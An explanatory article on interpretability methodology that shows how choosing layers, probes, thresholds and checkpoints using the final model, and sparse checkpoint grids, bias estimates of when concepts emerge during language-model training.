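# Endpoint anchoring and checkpoint sampling bias in studies of representations over training

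## How studies track representations through training

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Training a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes hundreds of thousands of these adjustments, called steps. Each step nudges the model toward better predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers sometimes save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can measure the network's internal activity at each checkpoint from a run and ask when the network began to encode some property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural. The training step that a study assigns to the appearance of a concept, under a stated rule, is the concept's emergence date.

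Endpoint anchoring and checkpoint sampling bias can both distort estimates of when a representation forms during training. Endpoint anchoring means making an analysis choice using the final model and applying it to earlier checkpoints. Checkpoint sampling bias is the error that comes from having few or unevenly spaced checkpoints.

### Why researchers turned to training histories

Most interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, examines models after training has ended. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, objected to this in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. Drawing on evolutionary biology, she argued that a structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training but no longer is. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which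 predict from short runs of preceding words. They learn longer-range patterns later, so vestigial structures are to be expected. Saphra conceded that causal claims still need interventions and that some simple claims need no training history. She proposed only that anyone analysing a trained model should run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints.

In an interview two years later, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gave an example from image classifiers. These networks often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. Performance improves when researchers intervene during training to keep these neurons from forming, even though it is natural to conclude from their presence that the network needs them.

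Developmental interpretability is a research programme that took shape in 2023, after a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical learning. Its founders focused on phase transitions, which are rapid, qualitative changes during training. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a model's structure forms in these transitions to organise the study of the rest. The hope for safety is that if a dangerous capability forms at an identifiable moment, developers could intervene then or stop the run. For this purpose, dating the capability too late is much worse than dating it too early. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the field's move from static analysis of trained models to study of the training process itself.

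### Layers, probes and scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a long vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and adds to it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released a family of transformers for studying training. The one-billion-parameter Pythia has 16 layers with 8 heads in each, and its hidden states have 2,048 numbers. The largest Pythia has 36 layers with 40 heads in each.

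A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes information about its input. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from that activity. The probe's performance at one layer and one checkpoint is the property's decodability, written S(ℓ, t), where ℓ is the layer and t is the training step. A study of a 16-layer model at 37 checkpoints therefore produces 592 scores, which it reduces to a single number, the emergence date.

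S can also be a measure other than a probe's accuracy. For an attention head, S can be how strongly the head attends to the token it should attend to. For a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary, S can be the strength of one feature. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks features this way with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted jointly to several checkpoints.

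The choice of S matters because a model can hold information that it does not use, or does not yet express. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example from Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own output layer prefers "is", but the finished model's output layer, given the same hidden state, prefers the correct "are". A probe that reads the hidden state directly bypasses both output layers. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, found a related gap across seven models when they split each layer's activity into components and measured how many they had to keep. Reproducing the activity took a median of 73% of the components, while preserving the model's predictions took 6.6%. Much of what a probe could find in a layer may therefore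 have little effect on the model's predictions.

### One study from concept to date

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined, among other things, when the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 1B begins to encode moral content. The design is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and every stage involves a choice that could have been made differently.

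1. The concept. "Moral content" here means the difference between a morally loaded sentence and a neutral one.
2. The examples. The probe sees 240 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", with 40 pairs for each of six moral themes.
3. The activity. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states over all tokens in the sentence. Reading only the last token would be an equally ordinary choice.
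4. The probe. It is linear, and it is a refitted probe: a new one at every layer of every checkpoint, scored on pairs held out from its training.
5. The checkpoints. There are 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000.
6. The summary over layers. The study takes the mean of all 16 layers. The best single layer would reach any given score at least as early.
7. The rule. The date is the first checkpoint at which the mean reaches 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50.

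With G for the checkpoint grid, the set of steps at which the study examines the model, the last three decisions fit on one line:

emergence date = the smallest t in G for which (1/16) × [S(1, t) + … + S(16, t)] ≥ 0.70

The mean was 0.760 at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the untrained network, so moral content "emerges at step 1,000". The data show only that the mean crossed 0.70 somewhere in the first 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. Another measurement in the same paper gives 0.731 at that checkpoint, so with a threshold of 0.75 the two measurements would put emergence at different steps.

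Changing the examples moves the date much further. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which no single word is strongly moral and the difference depends on context, such as lying to parents "to protect" a brother and lying "to humiliate" him. With the same probe and the same rule, the date becomes step 5,000, and it ranges from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on which pairs are in the test set. In a stricter transfer test, the probe is trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth, and its accuracy passes 0.70 by step 3,000. A classifier that uses only which words occur, with no language model, scores 0.86 on the easy pairs and 0.63 on the hard ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore interprets step 1,000 as the point when moral vocabulary becomes separable, which seems right, and bases the claim about context on the transfer test rather than on the order of the dates.

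### The public checkpoint grids

Few researchers can afford to train a large model, so most of these studies depend on checkpoints that others chose to save. The Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints per model: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion. All models trained on a given version of the data received it in the same order, which makes comparisons across sizes unusually well controlled.

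The density of Pythia's checkpoint grid depends on how one measures time. In log time, where each doubling of the step count has equal length, the grid has about one checkpoint per doubling up to step 2,000, but 63 between steps 64,000 and 128,000, which is also a single doubling. A good deal happens early in training. For example, He and colleagues found that Pythia's output layer reorganises between roughly steps 512 and 1,600, and the public grid has only one checkpoint inside that window, at step 1,000.

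The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), train for far longer, and their public checkpoints start at very different points in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives the first available checkpoints for the original OLMo 1B and for OLMoE, a related model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. For the second generation, Ai2 promises checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps" in its *OLMo* code repository, but this does not appear to hold for the 1B model. Ai2 released extra early checkpoints for that model in 2025, and the model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as common to both sets, which implies that the original checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart.

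| Release | First checkpoint after step 0 | End of main training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | step 143,000 (300 billion) |
| OLMo 1B | step 1,000 (2 billion) | step 1,454,000 (3.0 trillion) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | step 5,000 (20 billion) | step 1,223,842 (5.1 trillion) |
| OLMo 2 1B, original | step 10,000 (21 billion) | step 1,907,359 (4.0 trillion) |
| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | step 1,000 (2.1 billion) | stops at step 36,000 (76 billion) |
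| OLMo 2 7B | step 150 or earlier (0.6 billion) | step 928,646 (3.9 trillion) |
| Olmo 3 7B | step 1,000 (4.2 billion) | step 1,413,814 (5.9 trillion) |

The early checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, which supplied the 37 used in the moral-content study, come from a rerun. The rerun starts from the same initial weights, but Ai2 warns that its results are not identical to the original run's because large-scale training is not deterministic. Strictly, then, a date from these checkpoints applies to the rerun, which is similar but not identical to the run that produced the released model. Other developers save checkpoints less often. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a spacing of about 210 billion tokens for Apertus-8B, another open model, so the first interval alone is more than two thirds the length of Pythia's entire training.

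Analysts then use only some of the released checkpoints, usually to save computing time. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses all 154 checkpoints for the smallest Pythia model and 20 for the others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) skips the nine public checkpoints between Pythia's steps 3,000 and 13,000. Researchers can also retrain a small model and save checkpoints more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this with the 14-million-parameter Pythia, saving every 100 steps for the first 20,000, though with the data in a different order.

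### Which measurement, and when

Endpoint anchoring affects what a study measures, while checkpoint sampling bias affects when it measures, so the two need different remedies. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a concept becomes readable at layer 5 at step 800 and at layer 12 only at step 5,400, but is most readable at layer 12 in the finished model. An analyst who therefore picks layer 12, and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dates the concept to step 6,000. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would improve the date to step 5,400, which is still 4,600 steps late because the analyst is still measuring the wrong layer. Scoring every layer at the original checkpoints would give step 1,000, which is 200 steps late.

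Xu dates induction heads in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, which is an example of sampling bias. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is also at 20 billion tokens, so this figure is only an upper limit, and the heads could have formed much earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the smaller models of the original work on induction heads.

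Even careful designs can have endpoint anchoring. Reblitz-Richardson refits every probe and averages over every layer, so neither step depends on the finished model. But the harder sentence pairs were validated on the finished OLMo 2 1B, so the study tracks a test already known to work at the end of training. Saphra recommends checking claims about a trained model by running the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints. This works well for that purpose, but using it to date when a representation forms would produce both endpoint anchoring and checkpoint sampling bias.

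"Endpoint anchoring" and "checkpoint sampling bias" are descriptive names and do not appear to be established terms. The closest term in recent work is "endpoint-dependent", which *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies to its own score for how much each training example contributed to the final weights. Moving the reference point from step 143,000 to step 140,000 barely changed the ranking of examples (a mean rank correlation of 0.997), but much earlier reference points gave markedly different rankings.

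### Two questions about the same concept

Whether an anchored choice is a mistake depends on whether researchers want to know when the final model's mechanism formed or when the model first represented the concept by any means. It is often unclear which of these two events a published date refers to.

In Xu's study of induction heads, two ways of comparing the early and final circuits give very different results. Within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, the screen for induction heads already picks out two thirds of the heads in the final circuit. But when Xu screened all heads afresh at each checkpoint, the early and final circuits had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33, counting the heads they share as a fraction of all heads in either. Both results can hold because some early heads do induction for a while and then stop. For example, if 20 heads pass the screen early and 12 of them later stop,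 the remaining 8 could be two thirds of a final circuit of 12 heads, but the overlap would be only 8 out of 24, or one third.

A study that picks its heads from the finished model and traces them backwards misses those 12 heads. This is fine if the goal is to describe the history of the surviving heads, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* makes this scope explicit when it plots the scores of "the heads that become induction heads". It is a problem if the study reports the resulting date as the time the model learned to do induction, since other heads may have been doing induction earlier.

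Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint is a good way to study when a model first represents a concept, because the probe will find the concept wherever it is and in whatever form. But high accuracy at both step 1,000 and step 36,000 is not evidence that the model kept one representation throughout, since the two probes may be reading completely different patterns.

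## Choosing layers and hyperparameters on the final model

A researcher using a probe has to choose which layer it will read. Studies of finished models usually try every layer and keep the best. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers of a model and took the earliest one with the highest score. It used only training examples for this, so the choice of layer could not inflate the results of the later evaluation. This is a sound way to build a detector for a finished model.

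The same method causes trouble in a study of training history, where the analyst picks the layer with the best score at the last checkpoint and plots that layer's score at all the earlier ones. This makes the last checkpoint the anchor checkpoint, the one used to choose the layer. The curve omits what other layers were doing earlier, and chance errors tend to inflate its final point.

### Why the final choice gives a late date

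Write ℓ* for the layer with the highest score at the end of training. At every step t,

S(ℓ*, t) ≤ the largest of S(1, t), S(2, t), …, S(L, t)

where L is the number of layers. This must hold because S(ℓ*, t) is itself one of the scores on the right. The history of the chosen layer can therefore never lie above the best-layer history, though the two meet at the final step. Whatever fixed threshold a study uses, the best-layer history reaches it at the same checkpoint or an earlier one. The two dates agree if ℓ* is among the first layers to reach the threshold. They differ if a concept is readable at one layer first and only later at the layer that ends up best.

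Here are invented scores, in percent, for a concept that moves from layer 6 to layer 12:

| Step | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Best layer at that step | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 64 | 82 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 83 | 83 | 81.5 |
| 143,000 | 78 | 90 | 90 | 84 |

With a threshold of 80%, an analyst who chooses the layer with the best final score picks layer 12 and dates the concept to step 10,000. Choosing the best layer at each checkpoint dates it to step 1,000. Averaging over layers, as Reblitz-Richardson does, involves no hindsight but also gives step 10,000 here, because layer 12's low early scores lower the mean.

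### Whether the best layer moves

How much this matters depends on whether the ranking of layers changes during training in real models. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, found that it does. They retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer model that learns from text in 100 languages, and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. The top layer learned most tasks early, and lower layers then caught up and often overtook it. The best layer beat the top one by an average of 7.59 accuracy points at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, and by 2.93 points at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

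Blevins and colleagues also computed the average layer, weighted by performance, at each checkpoint. It fell by up to 2.79 layers on the grammatical task and 2.49 on the sentence task. This average can change while the best single layer stays the same, so these figures cannot be converted directly into dates. But an analyst who picked the best layer at the end of this run would often pick a lower layer and miss the top layer's early success. The study's main results use the top layer throughout, by convention rather than endpoint anchoring. That was probably a lucky choice for early dates in this model, but it worked less well late in training, when the top layer lost information that lower layers still held.

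Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, likewise took their main curves from one layer, layer 8 of the 12-layer model ALBERT, without giving a reason. At that layer, the performance of a probe for who did what to whom in a sentence peaks at around 150,000 of the million training steps and then declines slightly. In their plots of individual layers, the layers near the output start out worse than those near the input, overtake them and later decay, so choosing a different layer would have changed when learning appeared to peak.

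Some concepts have no single best layer to follow. The probes in *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) can draw on all layers, with a learned weight for each. For grammatical dependencies and the names of people and places, the probes give strong weight to both early and late layers at the first checkpoints. The weights become more specialised as training goes on, but they do not settle on one layer.

Other evidence suggests that choosing a layer on the final model may do little harm. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses properties of a text, such as its length and punctuation, to predict how many dimensions a model's activity occupies near that text. In Apertus, the intermediate layer was the most predictable at all seven checkpoints, so choosing it on the final model would have done no harm. However, the first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, and the layers'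 ranking could have changed before then. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest a modest shift. In the first 36,000 steps, the signal for context-dependent moral content is concentrated in layers 8 to 10, while the finished model's score of 0.858 comes from layer 7. If neighbouring layers develop similarly, a shift of that size should barely affect the date.

Fixing a layer in advance avoids choosing it with hindsight, but it may still be the wrong layer to study. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows middle-layer activity throughout, which is a reasonable default. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), however, probes for addition, multiplication and sorting in a very small transformer (405,000 parameters) improved 3 to 11 times as much in deep layers as in shallow ones. Studying only a shallow layer of that model would have revealed little of this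 improvement.

Reporting every layer lets readers check the choice of layer, but what they see still depends on the score. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives full layer curves for checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In both models, probes got worse at identifying a word's dictionary form as the model trained. But in OLMo 2, the probes' advantage over a control task grew steadily. Depending on the score, an analyst could therefore describe the same information as fading or as becoming clearer, and might pick a different layer.

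### A false rise at the last checkpoint

So far the scores have been exact. Real scores contain errors, partly because the number of test examples is limited. At 80% accuracy, for instance, 400 test examples give a standard error of 2 percentage points.

Now imagine 24 layers that are all equally good, with a true score of m. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The layer that comes out on top at the final step does so purely by luck, and its expected score is

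E[highest final score] = m + σ × E[largest of 24 standard normal values] ≈ m + 1.95σ

With σ = 2 points, the expected inflation is about 3.9 points. It affects only the final checkpoint, because the winning layer's errors at earlier checkpoints did not affect the selection and average out to zero. If a concept had been equally readable since the first checkpoint, at 80%, its curve would hover around 80% and end near 84%.

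Choosing the layer on the final model can produce a false date for when a concept emerged. With a threshold of 82%, the chosen layer has a 16% chance of passing at any one earlier checkpoint, but a 98% chance at the last checkpoint, where it was chosen for having the highest score. With three earlier checkpoints, the study will date the concept to the final step about 59% of the time, even though nothing changed during training.

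The 3.9 points is close to a worst case because it assumes independent errors. Neighbouring layers have similar activity, and their probes are usually tested on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so r = 0.9 reduces it to 1.2 points. Errors can also persist from one checkpoint to the next. In the example with independent layers, if a layer's error at step t has correlation ρ with its error at the end, the expected inflation at step t is ρ × 3.9 points. The false jump then becomes a gradual rise, which is harder to recognise as false.

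Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured selection inflation in networks that process electrical recordings of the brain. They chose a layer using separate validation data and compared its test score with the highest test score of any layer. The highest score exceeded the chosen layer's score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the best layer on the test data reversed the result of comparing it with the output layer.

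The inflation seems to be smaller in language models. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 12 layers in each of 16 finished models for facts about spelling. The best layer's score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on held-out data, depending on the task. They note that their held-out selection was not fully separate from the test data, so the true gap could be somewhat larger. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that scores vary smoothly across layers and that the top three layers differ by less than 0.015, which limits how much a lucky choice of layer can raise the score. Even so, nine of its 12 models scored lower on a separate test set than on the validation data, as selection inflation would predict.

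The choice of layer can be very unstable even when it inflates the score only slightly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 different splits of its data. Layer 30 came out best in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The scores of layer 30 and its neighbours were statistically indistinguishable, so the choice hardly affects the final score. It could still affect an emergence date if those layers developed at different times.

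All these measurements are of scores in finished models. No published study appears to have directly measured how much choosing a layer on the final model shifts an emergence date. The direction of the bias follows from the arithmetic, but its usual size is unknown.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain scans, where an analyst may choose among 100,000 locations rather than 24 layers. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls it "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. This distorts the results unless they would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no real effect.

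One of their simulations closely resembles the layer problem. They created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They then selected the locations where activity was higher in A than in D, and used the same data to test whether it was also higher in A than in B. The test found a significant difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test should find one in about 5. An analyst makes the same error by picking a layer for its high score at the final checkpoint (A) and then reporting that the score rose from an earlier checkpoint (B).

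In another demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected locations using all the data and only then divided the data into training and test sets. A classifier appeared to identify both what a person was seeing and what task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. After the researchers corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task, but only to about 75% for what the person was seeing. Circular selection can therefore exaggerate a real effect as well as create a false one.

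They also examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, and 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a main claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small. The same caution applies to training histories, where a 2-point selection error does not explain a concept's rise from 52% to 90%.

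Selecting by starting values creates the opposite illusion. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes grouping neurons by their activity before a treatment. The neurons that began low then appear to rise, even when the population as a whole has not changed, because some were low only by chance. In the same way, an analyst who picked a layer for its high score at the first checkpoint would see a false decline.

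### Taking the best layer at every checkpoint

Choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint removes the hindsight that comes from using the final model. But it inflates the score at every checkpoint instead of only the last, which tends to make representations seem to emerge earlier than they do.

Suppose all 24 layers have a true score of 76%, the threshold is 80%, and the errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 2 points. A layer fixed in advance has a 2.3% chance of passing at a given checkpoint. The best of the 24 has a 42% chance, and over three checkpoints the chance of at least one false crossing is 81%. Adding checkpoints raises this chance, because the date is set by the first crossing and each checkpoint is another opportunity for a false one. In an untrained network whose layers all have a true score of 50%, the best layer would score about 54% on average.

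Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this inflation, but a best-layer curve may still combine different signals. Acharya and colleagues found an early signal about a tenth of the way through the layers, of similar strength in models of every size, and a late signal past the halfway point that grew with model size. They warn that taking the peak over all layers mixes the two. If the same happens during training, the best-layer curve shows when the information was readable in some layer, but not how any one representation developed.

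### Token positions and regularisation

An analyst can choose other settings on the final model besides the layer. The earlier inequality still holds if c stands for a full configuration (layer, token position and probe settings), so at every training step, the configuration that scores best on the final model scores no higher than the best configuration for that step.

Searching over hyperparameters as well as layers gives more chances for a high score by luck. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) searched jointly over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three strengths of regularisation. It chose the best configuration by cross-validation and then scored it on separate examples, so its result for the finished model is not inflated in this way. In a 24-layer model, that search would cover 288 configurations. With independent errors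 of 2 points, the best score would be inflated by about 5.7 points on average, compared with 3.9 for a search over layers alone. The real figure would be lower because many of the configurations are nearly the same.

The best token position for a probe may change as a model becomes more capable. Acharya and colleagues probed for a word's last letter at the word itself and at the end of a question about it. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe beat a baseline by 0.307 at the word and 0.257 at the end of the question. In the much larger Phi-4, the end of the question was better, by 0.434 to 0.344. These are separate finished models, so they only suggest what could happen within one training run. If a single model changed in the same way as it learned, choosing the position on the final checkpoint would hide the earlier signal at the word itself.

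Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, so that the probe does not fit accidents in its training examples. The right strength depends on the scale of the activity, which changes during training. In ridge regression, a common form, the penalty multiplies the probe's weight along each principal direction of the activity by

v / (v + λ)

where v is the variance of the activity in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a concept lies along a direction with a variance of 9 in the finished model but only 0.25 early in training. With λ = 1, the probe keeps 90% of its weight on the concept at the end but only 20% early on. An irrelevant direction with a variance of 9 would keep 90% at both times. The early probe may then score badly even though the information is there, which delays the date. Rescaling the activity at every checkpoint before fitting the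 probe reduces this problem.

Bernas and colleagues avoid most of these choices. They refit their components at each of eight checkpoints and six depths, and use separate examples for fitting, selecting and testing. They apply the same penalty at every checkpoint, which makes the checkpoints comparable, and they do not tune it on the finished model. However, the share of components they find necessary holds only for that penalty.

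### Thresholds set on the final model

The threshold can also depend on the finished model. Blevins and colleagues record when a model reaches 98% of its best score, so the threshold depends on scores that may come much later. In the table of invented scores, this threshold is 80.4% for layer 6, which reaches it at step 1,000, and 88.2% for layer 12, which reaches it only at step 143,000.

Selection inflation matters more under such a rule, because a final score that is 2 points too high raises the threshold for every earlier checkpoint by about 2 points. If the curve climbs by 20 points with each doubling of training steps, this delays the date by a tenth of a doubling. On a plateau that climbs by 1 point per doubling, the delay is two doublings, so the date falls at four times as many training steps.

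A threshold can also decide which components enter a study. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder to the last checkpoint of Pythia 12B and used it to trace concepts through 25 checkpoints. They kept a feature only if its label scored above 0.9 on a test with ten text snippets, five that activate the feature and five that do not. To pass, a label must have no misses and at most one false alarm. A label that is right about each snippet 80% of the time has roughly a one in four chance of passing, so some weak labels probably passed by luck.

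Xu ran a direct test of whether a threshold from the final model suits earlier checkpoints. The score in this case is a head's selectivity, the attention it gives to the correct earlier token divided by what it would give if it spread its attention evenly. To find out how high selectivity can go by chance, Xu replaced the correct token with one at a random position, 500 times at each of five checkpoints of Pythia 1B:

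| Step | 99th percentile by chance | Maximum by chance | Highest real selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.3 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 |

The 99th percentile stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so a noise threshold set at the final model's 99th percentile would work about equally well at the other four checkpoints. The maximum ranges from about 7 to 767 because it depends on a few extreme draws. A threshold set at the final model's maximum would exclude every real head at all five checkpoints.

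This is good evidence that the noise level is stable from step 1,000 onwards, but Xu did not test any earlier checkpoint. The result also does not justify Xu's higher threshold of 50 for deciding which heads belong to the induction circuit. The strongest induction head in the finished model has a selectivity of 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, the next checkpoint in Xu's main series. A threshold of 50 therefore dates this head to step 3,000, while a threshold of 2 would date it to step 512 or earlier, if the noise level was already that low. Xu first detects induction heads in the main series at step 3,000, but that series skips step 1,000, which the noise test included. At least one head had already reached 125 by step 1,000, well above the threshold of 50.

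## Applying the final model's probe to earlier checkpoints

After choosing a layer, an analyst can save work by training one probe on the final model, where the concept is usually clearest, and running it unchanged on every earlier checkpoint. This frozen probe makes the final model the anchor checkpoint for the probe's weights, so even in the right layer it can miss a concept that earlier checkpoints encoded differently.

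### Three ways to read an old checkpoint

Suppose researchers have 1,000 labelled sentences and want to know whether the checkpoint at step 2,000 encodes a concept. They could test this in any of three ways.

1. Frozen probe. Train a probe on the final model's activity for half of the sentences. Run the other half through the step-2,000 checkpoint and score that activity with the same weights and threshold.
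2. Refitted probe. Train a new probe on the step-2,000 activity for the first half of the sentences, and score it on the second half.
3. Aligned probe. Run unlabelled text through both checkpoints and fit a map that turns the step-2,000 activity into the closest match for the final activity. Apply this map to the step-2,000 activity for the second half of the sentences, then score the result with the frozen probe.

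The frozen probe tests whether the earlier checkpoint already encoded the concept in its final form. The refitted probe tests whether the concept was readable in any form that kind of probe can use. The aligned probe tests whether the earlier checkpoint's activity can be mapped onto the final model's activity well enough for the final probe to work. One training run can therefore give three different emergence dates, all correct, because each probe answers a different question.

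### Why a frozen probe confuses absence with rotation

A linear probe measures how far the activity lies along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. Take two equally likely classes whose activity is normally distributed, with averages a distance d apart and noise of standard deviation s in every direction. The best probe points from one average to the other, with its threshold halfway between them. Each average is then d/2 from the threshold, so

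refitted accuracy = Φ(d / 2s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x.

Now suppose the final model's probe points at an angle a to the best direction at the old checkpoint. Along the final direction, the averages are only d cos a apart, but the noise is still s. If the threshold stays at the midpoint,

frozen accuracy = Φ(d cos a / 2s)

With d/s = 4, a refitted probe scores 97.7% at every angle. A frozen probe scores 95.8% at 30 degrees, 84.1% at 60 degrees, 63.6% at 80 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees.

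The frozen score depends only on the product of d and cos a, so it cannot separate a weak concept from a strong one that has turned. In this table, the aligned probe uses a map that recovers the rotation perfectly:

| Concept at the old checkpoint | Frozen | Refitted | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength, final direction | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Full strength, 80 degrees away | 63.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
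| About one sixth strength, final direction | 63.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Absent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The frozen probe passes an 80% threshold only when the concept's direction at the earlier checkpoint is within about 65 degrees of the final one. If a concept has been at full strength since step 1,000 but its direction turns slowly afterwards, the frozen probe gives the date when the direction came close enough to the final one, rather than when the concept appeared. As with layers, the error makes the date too late, because the frozen probe is one of the linear probes that refitting could have produced.

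The midpoint assumption also overstates the frozen probe's accuracy. If the average activity drifts by 2s along the probe's direction during training, one class ends up centered on the threshold, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 75% even without rotation. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but rotation still lowers it.

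### How far the directions turn

*Subspace Chronicles* (2023) measured this turning in the MultiBERTs, which are retrained versions of the early language model BERT. The official checkpoints run to 2 million steps, but the first trained one is at step 20,000, and scores on many tasks had already levelled off by then. The researchers therefore retrained the early stages and saved 29 more checkpoints for each of five random starts. They fitted a new probe for each of nine tasks at every checkpoint, 2,610 probes in all. The tasks ranged from identifying parts of speech to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

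Each probe defines a subspace, the small set of directions it uses to tell a task's classes apart. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when scores rose fastest, the angle between the subspaces of neighbouring checkpoints was about 45 degrees. By the end of training it was 5 to 20 degrees. The rotation per step slowed even more, because the early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the official ones about 70,000 on average. The part-of-speech subspace kept rotating after step 10,000, although part-of-speech scores had nearly levelled off by then.

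These angles are between neighbouring checkpoints, so they do not directly give the error of a frozen probe, which depends on the angle between each checkpoint and the final model. If each of the nine turns between steps 1,000 and 10,000 went in an unrelated direction, the cosine of the total angle would be the product of their cosines, and the total angle would be about 87 degrees. A frozen probe with d/s = 4 would then score about 54%. The true total could be smaller if some turns reverse others, or if part of each measured angle comes from errors in fitting the two probes.

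Dictionaries can also fail to transfer from one checkpoint to another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, transferred a sparse autoencoder between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, was 0.907 on the autoencoder's own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. When McCann first fitted a rotation between the checkpoints, explained variance on the other checkpoint rose to 0.73.

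Some frozen probes may still work over the same interval. The size of McCann's rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, or an angle of about 44 degrees. By the formula above, a frozen probe with d/s = 4 would still score about 93% at that angle. A probe needs only one distinction to survive, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct all of the activity. But this estimate comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and the direction for a particular concept may turn much more than the average.

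Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activity vectors restored their performance, so the information was still there. In another experiment, Dingeto trained models to make their activity resemble a reconstruction of itself. Newly fitted probes failed too, which showed that this training had removed the information, not just moved it.

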